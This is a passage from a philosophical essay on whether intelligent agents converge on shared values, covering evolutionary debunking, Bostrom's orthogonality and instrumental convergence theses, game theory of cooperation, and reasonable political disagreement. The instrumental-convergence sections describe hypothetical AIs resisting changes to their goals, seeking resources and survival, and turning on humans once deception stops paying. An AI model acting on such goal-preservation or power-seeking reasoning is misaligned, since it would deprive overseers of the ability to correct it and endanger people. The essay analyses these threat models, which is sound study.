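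Mathematics is a harder case for the test. Numbers do not act on anyone's senses as the Moon does, yet few people think mathematicians agree only because of their upbringing. A moral realist can say that people might likewise agree about ethics because they all see the force of the same arguments. That explanation seems acceptable when a stranger can check each step of the argument, as with a proof. Gewirth tried to supply such an argument for ethics, but its disputed step keeps it from meeting that standard.

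### Evolution and the consistent Caligula

In 2006 the American philosopher Sharon Street raised a similar problem for human values as a whole, which she called a Darwinian dilemma. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, because creatures that looked after their young and returned favours tended to leave more descendants. A moral realist has to explain how this influence relates to moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks.

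If evolution's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had pushed people towards that truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course. If there is a relation, the realist presumably has to say that our ancestors did better because they could detect moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science. Parents who care for their children have more surviving children, and adding that parents really ought to care for them explains nothing further. She concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of the beings doing the valuing, so beings with a different evolutionary history could value different things without being mistaken.

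Parfit replied that evolution gave humans a general ability to respond to reasons, much as it gave cheetahs speed, and that people can apply this ability to questions that never affected survival. People have proved theorems about infinity, for example, though our ancestors did not need them to survive. The reply is most convincing for moral views that selection would hardly have favoured, such as concern for distant strangers. It is less convincing for starting points like the badness of one's own pain, which selection would have instilled whether or not they were true.

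Street's own view implies that a fully informed and perfectly consistent Caligula, who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible, would have most reason to torture them. She accepts this uncomfortable consequence, but she thinks real people are never much like him. An actual torturer almost certainly has other desires that his cruelty frustrates, and everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him.

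In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit used an example to argue that someone can be consistent and well informed but still irrational. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He will choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs. Parfit thought his preference irrational because the fact that a pain will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it. If Parfit is right, Caligula may also be ignoring a reason that everyone has, namely a reason not to cause suffering.

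Street answered in the paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to Richard Chappell's post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she points out that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, because the earlier self arranges an agony that the later one will bitterly regret. Readers may therefore be reacting to the conflict rather than to the indifference. If the man did not mind the pain even on the Tuesday, there would be no conflict, but it is doubtful whether he would then be suffering, and his preference would no longer look so strange.

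Parfit could describe a third man, who suffers terribly every Tuesday and approves of this even while he is in pain. Most people would probably call him irrational too. But Street can reply that evolution also explains this reaction, since humans evolved to care about pain on every day of the week.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) grants that Parfit's man may be irrational. The man could still be superb at prediction, planning and finding means to his ends, which is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns intelligence in this sense, so he can discuss such minds without settling whether they are rational. The thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle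 go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. Bostrom also says that the thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy.

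Hume thought that beliefs can never motivate without a desire. If he was right, learning moral facts could not by itself give an AI moral motives. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent's other desires might override whatever its beliefs moved it to do. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate, or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Even if fully understanding a moral fact always motivated an agent, one that plans brilliantly might lack some faculty that full understanding requires.

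That last defence makes the thesis easier to accept but also a weaker objection to convergence, since Kantians expect shared values only among agents that are rational in their fuller sense of the word.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others might take five planets' worth of material to write down. He sets aside these goals and the dispute over moral realism, and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

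Some of Armstrong's arguments concern how people might build such agents. One standard design gives a program a utility function, which scores possible outcomes, and has it look for the action with the best expected score. The search works the same way whatever the scores are, so a designer could swap one goal for another. Not all AIs have this design, so Armstrong also appeals to the variety of human beings, who include saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. If people can build AIs at all, they could presumably build one with any goal some human has had.

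In his most persuasive argument, he imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers factual questions, connected to an ordinary AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The ordinary AI asks the oracle what each available action would lead to and picks the one that yields the most paperclips. Together, the two systems form a superintelligent agent with the goal of making paperclips. Anyone who thinks this is impossible must explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why it would refuse to help. They would have to believe that being good at forecasting gives a system moral motives, even if it only answers questions.

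Armstrong also argues that if all superintelligences were bound to converge, they would do so even if their designers did everything they could to prevent it. Designers often fail to give an AI the goal they intended, but this doesn't support convergence, because such accidents might scatter AIs over a wider range of goals. He claims to have made his thesis more likely for the AIs that people could actually build, but not to have proved it.

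### Possible minds and likely minds

The range of possible minds is weak evidence of which minds will exist, because developers do not choose goals at random. Similarly, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books are not, because writers do not choose letters at random. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the shift from a modest claim about what is possible in theory to a stronger one, and argues that this shift exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

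Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could value nothing but the digits of pi, and that such an AI would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. The second claim is about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't support it. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect most AIs to have rather human values, because people design and train them. Bostrom notes that an AI that began as a detailed copy of a human brain might keep some of that person's motives. Armstrong expects the first developers to aim for a narrow range of the possible goals, with varying success.

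The thesis therefore denies only that intelligence guarantees shared final values. Every AI that anyone builds could still have much the same values, but the cause might be their makers' similar aims and methods rather than their intelligence.

### Shared means

Agents with very different final goals may still behave alike. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some things are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping their current final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An AI that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to calculate digits of pi could both use more computers.

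If two agents both built power stations, this would be no better evidence of shared final values than the common human wish for health and wealth. Wanting the same means can even bring agents into conflict, since they may compete for the same land and fuel. Helping people can also be a means to another goal. Bostrom warns that an AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi might treat humans well only while this was the best way to get more digits, and turn on them when it wasn't.

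These shared means have exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much knowledge of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

Of the items on the list, keeping one's final goals bears most directly on convergence. An agent that wants paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if it stopped wanting them, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Two such agents with different final goals would each have a reason to resist adopting the other's goals.

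Bostrom allows that an agent may choose to change its goals. For example, it might need partners who will trust it only if it comes to value keeping promises as an end in itself. People do something similar when they decide to have a child, expecting to love the child in a way they cannot yet feel. Agents that all needed trustworthy partners might come to share a final value, though their need for partners would be enough to explain why they shared it.

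### Could an intelligent agent question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021) make the best objection to the thesis. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they argue that being good at reaching goals is only part of general intelligence, because a generally intelligent agent can also step back from a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. She may also stop playing because something more important has come up.

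Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a system to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. To have these thoughts, it must be able to look beyond the board. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that it could do this but could not realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think the orthogonality thesis is true of skill at reaching goals, but that nobody has given good grounds for extending it to general intelligence.

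But the thesis requires only that an AI could have such thoughts and keep its goal. Häggström (2021) makes a similar reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. An intelligent agent can consider the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese, and the more intelligent it is, the more likely it is to reject the claim. The Go player can likewise consider whether killing all humans is bad when it makes no difference to the number of games won, and if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the answer is no.

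Häggström applies the same reasoning to an AI that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. Its only standard for comparing the two is the number of paperclips each would produce, so it will nearly always keep its goal. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip AI rewrites its own goal. The two AIs then share a final value, but only because of the threat and the bribe.

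Häggström says that an AI that stopped making paperclips because it had found a worthier goal would show that its final goal had always been to make paperclips only until something worthier turned up. He admits that this argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal.

The assumption that intelligence leaves final values open would be false if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any such agent that did so had to act on them. Häggström calls this combination a tall order but does not rule it out. Müller and Cannon observe that humans revise their goals, but this does not establish the combination, because humans have many motives for revising them, as when an adult lets a child win because they already care about the child.

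Häggström regards the human habit of trying out one aim after another as a sign that we are confused about what we want. Williams's account of deliberation suggests a kinder interpretation. Someone with loyalties, ideals and a good imagination has a lot to deliberate from, so reflection may change her aims a great deal. An equally intelligent agent that cares only about Go has almost nothing else to deliberate from. How far reflection changes an agent's values may therefore depend less on its intelligence than on the variety of its motives.

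Häggström also describes a middle position, based on comments from Armstrong. He pictures an agent's final goal as moving through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, while every goal ends up at the same point if the tall order is true. There might instead be a limited number of resting points, each attracting the goals that start near it. Two equally able agents could then reflect for as long as they liked and still have different values, because they started near different resting points.

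## The case that shared circumstances produce shared values

According to the third position, shared pressures can lead very different minds to similar norms, such as keeping promises and paying debts, even if no argument compels them. An amoralist unpersuaded by Gewirth or Parfit still faces scarcity and rivals, and must deal again with the people he cheats. If agents' goals can settle in several places, where an agent ends up depends on where it starts, and minds that live under similar conditions may start close together.

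Creatures that depended on partners for long enough might come to value loyalty for its own sake, because evolution or upbringing favoured those who did. This goes further than the claim that most agents would want resources.

### Arithmetic and trade

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that people could converse with aliens willing to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. His first reason, an economic one, was that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He therefore expected any intelligence to develop ideas of objects, causes and goals, and ways of allocating what is scarce. An agent with time to solve only one of two problems has to choose between them, so the idea of cost is useful to it.

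His second reason was the sparseness principle, under which two fairly simple processes that produce similar things will usually produce identical things. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow had worked one by one through the possible sets of rules for Turing machines, which are very simple abstract computers. Of the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols longer by one. That is a form of counting, so a mind that searches through simple processes should find ordinary counting long before any alternative.

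Arithmetic has no close rivals because changing one part of it forces changes to the rest. Suppose someone leaves out the number 4 and says that 2 plus 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and once she has made all the changes needed to keep the system consistent, she has only renamed the numbers. If she makes 139 equal to 145 instead, then 6 equals zero, and the system is useless for counting.

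Minsky thought that utility and simple ideas about trade might be almost as easy to find, but he had no similar experiment for them and called his arguments very weak. He expected sparseness to fail for complicated things, which can vary in many ways. Paintings and constitutions are complicated, so his principle gives little reason to expect shared views about art or politics. Even in economics, it predicts shared concepts more than shared values. For example, Advisers A and C both understand the harm of losing a job but weigh it differently.

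### A weekly exchange

An agent can understand trade perfectly and still cheat. Repeated dealings may give it a reason not to.

Suppose a fisher and a grower swap a sack of fish for a sack of grain every week. They leave the sacks at a crossroads and never meet, so either can cheat by leaving an empty one. Each sack is worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other trader. The table gives the fisher's payoff first.

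| | Grower leaves a full sack | Grower leaves an empty sack |
|---|---|---|
| **Fisher leaves a full sack** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Fisher leaves an empty sack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they trade only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. So both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the trade has no fixed end. The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 next week is worth to a trader this week. It is lower if the traders are impatient or if the trade may soon stop. Each trader leaves full sacks until the other cheats, and after that leaves empty sacks forever. A trader facing this rule can compare two totals:

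- Never cheating brings 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ).
- Cheating now brings 4 this week and 1 in every later week, which equals 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

The first total is at least as large when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Above that level cooperation is stable, meaning neither trader gains by being the first to cheat. A more forgiving rule called tit-for-tat, which starts with a full sack and then copies the other trader's last move, has the same threshold in this example. Neither rule requires the traders to like each other or hold any ethical views.

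Other arrangements are also stable. If both traders always leave empty sacks, neither gains by leaving a full one, so permanent distrust is stable at every value of δ. The fisher might also cheat every third week and threaten to stop trading if the grower objects. The grower would then average 2 a week, which is still more than the 1 he would get without trade, and the fisher would average about 3.3. This arrangement is stable once δ reaches about 0.65. In another pair with the same needs, the grower might cheat the fisher instead. Greater patience doesn't determine which terms traders will reach, because it makes unequal arrangements stable as well as equal ones.

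There are even more possibilities when agents judge one another by reputation. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) compares the stability of 524,800 moral systems and how much cooperation they produce, counting systems that differ only in how they label reputations as one. Many of these candidates may not last, but if only one in a thousand did, there would still be more than 500 lasting moralities.

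### Seven behaviours in 60 societies

Human societies provide some evidence of how similar the resulting values are in practice. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) argues that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. It derives seven behaviours from the several types of cooperation problem identified in game theory, and predicts that every culture will regard them as good.

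They tested this on anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, chosen to cover the world's main regions and to limit how many shared a history. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of the researchers judged whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad, and a third person who did not know the hypothesis checked the relevant paragraphs.

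| Behaviour | Societies where they found it praised | Passages praising it |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 218 |
| Helping family | 47 | 214 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 151 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 |

Of the 962 judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a show of dominance, though seven other passages about them supported respect for property.

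The low figure for dividing resources doesn't mean that the other 51 societies disapproved of it, since the anthropologists may not have mentioned it. But the near-unanimity is less impressive than it looks, because the coders could count the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as praise. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns that such research also suffers from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding.

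The agreement is also very general. Nearly every society respected property, but Curry and colleagues noticed considerable variation in who could own what, including whether people could own one another, so a slaveholder and an abolitionist can both believe in respecting property. The societies also seemed to rank the seven values differently, with some putting family before the group and others the reverse, but the study could not measure this. In a published comment on the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example of such a difference within Confucianism. Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi said a son should follow righteousness when it conflicts with his father's wishes. Wong doubts that every serious conflict of this kind has a single correct resolution.

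Other critics object that much of morality has little to do with cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom points to the treatment of the dead and to rules about sex. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite the Indian prohibition on killing cows and the widespread opposition to selling kidneys, even when both buyer and seller would gain. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review, objects that the theory neglects disgust. Curry and colleagues reply that disgust becomes a moral matter when it helps people cooperate, for example by making them dispose of bodies that could spread disease. They also suggest that Hindus may protect cows because they regard them as family. Either reply might be correct, but the theory is difficult to refute if it can stretch the idea of cooperation this far.

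Smith and Kurzban also describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more thought it fairer to pay each in proportion to their work, and the other thought it fairer to split the money equally. Curry and his co-authors accept that people favour whichever form of cooperation benefits them most. The fisher and the grower would have the same dispute, since both want to trade but on different terms.

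It is also unclear whether circumstances caused the agreement. All 60 societies consist of humans, who share inherited instincts as well as problems, and the study can't separate their effects. A better test would be whether values change when circumstances do. The theory predicts that societies that depend on different kinds of cooperation will rank the seven values differently. If that is right, circumstances explain some moral disagreement as well as agreement.

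### Competition among AIs

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge applied similar reasoning to a world with many competing AIs. He argued that competition need not eliminate every value that doesn't help an AI gain resources, as some people fear, because human kindness itself evolved under fierce competition. People who help one another can defeat people who fight among themselves, but their group will last only if it can deter cheats. In his view, affection supports mutual help, anger makes people punish cheats, and envy discourages large differences in power. Cultures later developed these drives into ideas such as duty and justice, and into institutions such as democracy. He thinks societies of AIs might develop similar values and institutions for similar reasons.

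Millidge doesn't expect this to happen everywhere. He gives six conditions:

- The agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain from dealing with one another.
- Cheating is possible, so they need ways to prevent it.
- They remember past dealings and know one another's reputations.
- They can communicate well enough to coordinate.
- They cannot work out the best action in every case, so they rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

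One reader of the talk objected that evolution could have solved the same problems in several ways, perhaps producing tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Another reader answered that a drive can stabilise cooperation even if its details vary. Both points seem right, and how much they matter depends on which details people care about. Merchants who kept their promises out of affection might be as good to trade with as merchants who kept them for fear of disgrace, but only the affectionate merchants would be likely to visit a sick partner who had nothing left to sell.

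One of Millidge's own examples also supports this objection. Plankton remain extremely diverse even though they compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. He uses them to show that competition need not make everything alike, which is a good answer to the original fear. But the example also suggests that AIs competing under the same conditions could end up with very different values.

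Another reader distinguished caring about friendship for its own sake from finding it useful. As a child, he used to ask his parents to drive him places, but he stopped almost as soon as the habit was no longer useful to him. Evolution gave humans a desire for friendship itself, but a sufficiently capable AI could work out the benefits of cooperation without that desire, and it might then drop an ally as easily as he dropped the habit. Someone who appears to be Millidge replied, accepting that AIs might often cooperate without including humans or having values that humans would think good.

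### Minds in different circumstances

Several of Millidge's conditions could fail for AIs, including the condition that the agents are separate. Suppose the fisher and the grower are copies of one AI that wants as much total benefit as possible and doesn't mind which copy receives it. Two full sacks produce a total of 6, one produces 4, and none produces 2. Each copy then does best by leaving a full sack whatever the other does, so neither needs gratitude or punishment. If each copy wanted the food for itself, they would face the original dilemma. Two AIs that merged into one would also escape the dilemma, though the merged AI's goal might be only a compromise between the original two.

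A reputation for honesty is valuable because a person who kept her word last year will probably keep it this year. That is less true of an AI whose owner can rewrite its goals overnight, and an AI whose owner erases its memory every evening can't return a favour from the day before. But AIs that could read one another's thoughts might hardly need reputations, or have much reason to admire honesty. Millidge suggests that deception might then become almost impossible, and that many human values would disappear because they exist to prevent it.

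An agent that depends little on others is more worrying. If the fisher became strong enough to take the grain every week and keep his fish, he would get 4 a week by force and only 3 by trading, so force would be the better choice however patient he was. One reader pointed out that humans have mostly been good to beings of similar power, but that their treatment of other species is not encouraging. Millidge notes that a coalition might still restrain an agent that is stronger than any other but weaker than all the others together. The coalition would protect the grower only if he was a member or its members cared about him.

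AIs that live under the same unusual conditions might converge with one another. If they could all restore themselves from backups, for example, they might agree that destroying a running copy was a minor loss. Humans could understand that view completely and still have good reason not to apply it to themselves, because they have no backups.

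## The case that several answers stay reasonable, tested on political disagreement

Humans and AIs with backups can disagree about destroying a running copy because their lives are different. According to the fourth position, agents who live in the same circumstances, share their evidence and reason well may also disagree without any of them making a mistake. Politics is a good test of this because citizens of one country have a lot in common and can still argue about taxes, guns and immigration for decades. But another explanation for those arguments is that most people know little about politics and believe what suits them or their friends.

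### Berlin and the conflict of values

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values with no single correct ranking. The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave its best-known defence in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, which attacked the old belief that all the things people rightly value must ultimately be compatible. He observed that equality and social justice both require limits on individual liberty, and that justice can conflict with generosity. He saw no reason to assume that these conflicts come from muddled thinking, and concluded that even wholly good and rational people with perfectly clear ideas could not be certain how to resolve them.

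Berlin thought some ways of resolving conflicts between values were unacceptable. In his view, some rules, such as those against torture and punishing people under retroactive laws, are so old and widely accepted that following them is part of being a normal human being. Two people who share his pluralism could therefore agree that a society of torturers is terrible and still disagree about how much liberty to give up for more equality.

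But values can conflict even when one choice is clearly best. A doctor who can prevent a murder only by breaking a patient's confidence has to sacrifice something, yet few people would doubt what she should do. Berlin shows that many choices involve a real loss. To show that good reasoners could choose differently, he would also need cases in which no option is best.

### Pie, sorbet and whipped cream

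The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such cases are common. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) describes someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet, when all that matters is which tastes better to her right now. She tries both and finds neither tastier. To test whether they are equally tasty, Chang suggests adding enough whipped cream to the pie to make it definitely tastier than it was. If the original pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, the improved pie must be tastier than the sorbet. But the diner may still find neither dessert tastier, in which case the original pie was not better than the sorbet, worse than it or equal to it.

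In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Two options on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Chang doubts that the diner just doesn't know which dessert is tastier, because the diner is the authority on how things taste to her and it is hard to see what information she lacks. The same is true of a patient deciding whether a week of severe pain would hurt more than a year of moderate headache. The options may have no common unit of value, but that does not prevent comparison. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement clearly adds more to a person's life.

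Vagueness is a more serious rival explanation. Perhaps "tastier" has no sharp boundary, as "bald" has none, and the two desserts are a borderline case. Chang accepts that the whipped-cream argument alone cannot rule this out, so she argues against vagueness separately. In *Hard Choices* she says that if it were indeterminate which option to choose, it would be rational to choose arbitrarily, which would not explain how hard such choices are.

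Chang has a different argument that options like these are comparable at all. Mozart is comparable to a hopeless sculptor, because he was clearly more creative. She then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. She thinks a slight improvement can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even if neither is better and they are not equal. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain counts as a heap. If "comparable" is vague, he argues, Chang's argument probably fails for the same reason. If it is precise, a critic has no reason to accept that a slight improvement could never make two artists incomparable.

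Parity and vagueness, as rival explanations, have similar implications for convergence. If the desserts are on a par, two diners with the same tastes could choose differently without error. If "tastier" is vague, an arbitrary choice is rational by Chang's own account, so both choices are again permissible.

The wage law provides a rough political version. With 4 lost jobs, the result was a net benefit of $20,000 on A's weight of 1 and a net loss of $60,000 on C's weight of 2. Suppose every weight between 1 and 2 is defensible. Raising each of the 100 workers' pay by a further $50 adds $5,000, which changes the results to a benefit of $25,000 and a loss of $55,000. The law is better than it was, but whether to pass it is as open as before. Only when the extra raise exceeds $600 a worker does the law come out ahead on every defensible weight. So a small improvement can leave a choice open,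 while a large one settles it. (Chang would not accept a range of weights as a definition of parity, but it shows why the whipped cream fails to settle anything.)

Advisers A and C each insist on one weight. If passing the law and rejecting it are on a par, both advisers are overconfident, and better reasoning should lead them to the same belief, that neither choice is better. They could still vote differently, so parity allows full agreement in belief alongside lasting disagreement about what to do.

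### Rawls and the burdens of judgment

John Rawls, an American political philosopher, asked why sincere attempts to reason together don't lead to agreement about politics or religion, when in the long run they seem to do so in natural science. He thought it too easy to blame selfishness or stupidity, because he wanted to know how reasonable people could disagree. His answer, set out by Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, and elsewhere, is a list of difficulties that he called the burdens of judgment:

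- The evidence may be complex and point in different directions.
- People who agree about which considerations matter may give them different weights.
- Concepts are vague, so people have to use judgement in hard cases.
- A person's whole experience of life affects how she assesses evidence and weighs values, and in a modern society people's experiences differ greatly.
- There may be considerations of different kinds on both sides of a question, which makes an overall judgement difficult.

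A and B disagreed about the wage law for the first of these reasons, and A and C for the second.

Rawls concluded that free institutions don't gradually remove such disagreements. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he calls a variety of reasonable but conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines the normal result of a free culture. He thought only oppression could keep a whole society committed to one such doctrine. Medieval Europe needed the Inquisition to stay Catholic, and he expected a society united around the ideas of Kant or John Stuart Mill to need force too.

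He still hoped for more limited agreement. A Catholic and a follower of Mill might both support freedom of conscience and equal political rights, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. They would then converge on some political principles without sharing the values behind them.

Rawls's position is more cautious than Berlin's. As *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* explains, his five burdens of judgment are meant to account for reasonable disagreement without relying on scepticism or value pluralism. A moral realist can accept all five and still believe that each political question has one right answer that is hard to find.

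For the same reason, the list doesn't show that much more capable reasoners would disagree. They could assess complex evidence better, and AIs that shared complete records of their experience might largely escape the fourth burden. Differences in how they weigh considerations are harder to remove. These might shrink like any other error if the realist is right, but if Berlin is right, no amount of ability would remove them, because there is no correct weight to find. Rawls explains why people living together should expect disagreement, but he leaves open what would happen without those burdens.

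### Cheap beliefs

The American philosopher Michael Huemer thinks most political disagreement is not reasonable. He considers four explanations for it: people make mistakes on difficult issues, lack information, have different fundamental values, or are irrational about politics. He thinks each contributes, but irrationality is by far the most important. He notes that geologists and linguists also face difficult questions, but they disagree less, hold their disputed views more tentatively and settle more of their disputes.

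The economist Bryan Caplan gives a similar account in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006). In one survey he cites, 41% of Americans thought foreign aid was one of the two largest items in the federal budget, while only 14% named Social Security, the state pension, which is far bigger. Caplan doubts that ignorance alone explains such errors. Ignorant people could say they don't know, and if they guessed at random, their errors would tend to cancel out. Instead, many people make the same mistake, and some get angry when corrected.

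Caplan's explanation is that a false political belief does almost no harm to the person who holds it. A man who underestimates the dangers of drink may ruin his life, but if he is wrong about immigration, his vote will almost certainly not change the result, so his own life will be no different. He can therefore believe whatever feels best. Huemer adds that what people want to believe depends on their interests, their self-image and the group they want to fit into. They then read sources they already agree with and look for flaws only in the other side's evidence.

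Huemer supports this with several facts about political beliefs. They correlate with race, sex and occupation, which have no bearing on whether the beliefs are true. Someone's view on one issue also helps predict her view on another, logically unrelated issue. Discussion rarely changes political beliefs, and people hold them with great confidence.

Some of this evidence fits Rawls's explanation equally well. A nurse and a farmer may disagree about regulation because they have seen different things at work. Views on separate issues could go together because they come from the same values, or because people trust the same few sources on everything. People's confidence is harder for Rawls to explain. Someone who finds a question difficult and knows that sensible people answer it differently ought to be less sure of her own answer. A pluralist might say that a person can be wholly committed to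 liberty while respecting people who care more about equality, but that would not justify certainty about a question of fact, such as whether a handgun ban reduces crime.

Both accounts could be correct, because Rawls deliberately set prejudice and self-interest aside, while Huemer is describing actual voters. But if Huemer is right, the amount of disagreement in today's politics is poor evidence of how much would remain among good reasoners. Better evidence comes from what happens when people know more, reason more skilfully or discuss the issues under better conditions.

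### Estimating what informed voters would want

Political scientists use a statistical method to estimate a population's "enlightened preferences", meaning the opinions it would have if everyone knew more about politics. Scott Althaus surveyed these studies in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). Caplan explains the method in an Econlib post (2008). Researchers test people on political facts, such as how many senators each state has. They also ask for people's policy views and record their income, sex, race, party and other traits. They then estimate how opinions vary with test scores among otherwise similar people, and calculate what public opinion would be if everyone had a very high score and nothing else about them changed.

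In a simplified example with invented numbers, a town has equal numbers of workers and managers, and the researchers want to measure support for a trade agreement.

| Group | Support among low scorers | Support among high scorers | Share with high scores | Actual support | Estimated support if all scored high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 30% | 40% | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| Managers | 50% | 70% | 60% | 62% | 70% |
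| Whole town | – | – | – | 47% | 55% |

The estimate turns a minority for the agreement into a majority, but workers and managers are 30 points apart both before and after the calculation. A large information effect is therefore not evidence of convergence. The researchers can also let knowledge affect each group differently. In Caplan's example, it might make the rich favour markets more and the poor favour government more. More information would then push the two groups further apart.

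According to Caplan, studies of this kind generally find that an informed public would be more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones. He admits he likes this result because it is closer to his own libertarian views.

The method depends on some large assumptions. The researchers compare people who already know a lot with people who don't, without teaching either group anything, and assume that the second group would think like the first if they learned the same facts. That may be wrong if well-informed people differ in ways that the survey didn't record, such as what they studied or whom they talk to. Opinions can also affect knowledge. Caplan gives the example of people who know a lot about reptiles and buy more of them, probably because they liked reptiles first. He thinks this is a smaller problem in politics, since few people study international trade for fun,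 but people with strong views probably follow the news more closely. Knowing some political facts also doesn't guarantee knowing the relevant ones, since someone who can name every Supreme Court justice may know very little about trade.

These studies make it plausible that ignorance affects what majorities want. They are much weaker evidence about whether informed people would agree with one another. Because the surveys measured opinions about policies, they provide no direct evidence about informed people's final values.

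### Skilled reasoners and unwelcome numbers

If more skill with evidence led to agreement, people who are good with numbers should agree about what a set of numbers shows. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then showed them a table of results from an imaginary experiment. In one version, the experiment was about a skin cream:

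| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with about 84% of those who did not, so the cream seems to have done harm. Many people see 223 and conclude instead that it works. In another version, the same numbers were counts of cities where crime had risen or fallen, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer.

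With the skin cream, more numerate people were more likely to be right, whichever answer was correct. With the handgun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics. Highly numerate participants were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the data supported their side than if the data contradicted it. Among less numerate participants, the difference was about 25 points. Kahan and his colleagues argued that people who are good with numbers use their skill selectively, doing the arithmetic only when they dislike the answer that looks right at first.

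Later attempts to find the same pattern have had mixed results. Matthew Nurse and Will Grant (2020) reported a similar one among Australians who interpreted figures about climate change. But Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Their result is not very encouraging for convergence, since they found no sign that numerical ability reduces partisan bias, but it does make the claim that ability worsens the bias doubtful.

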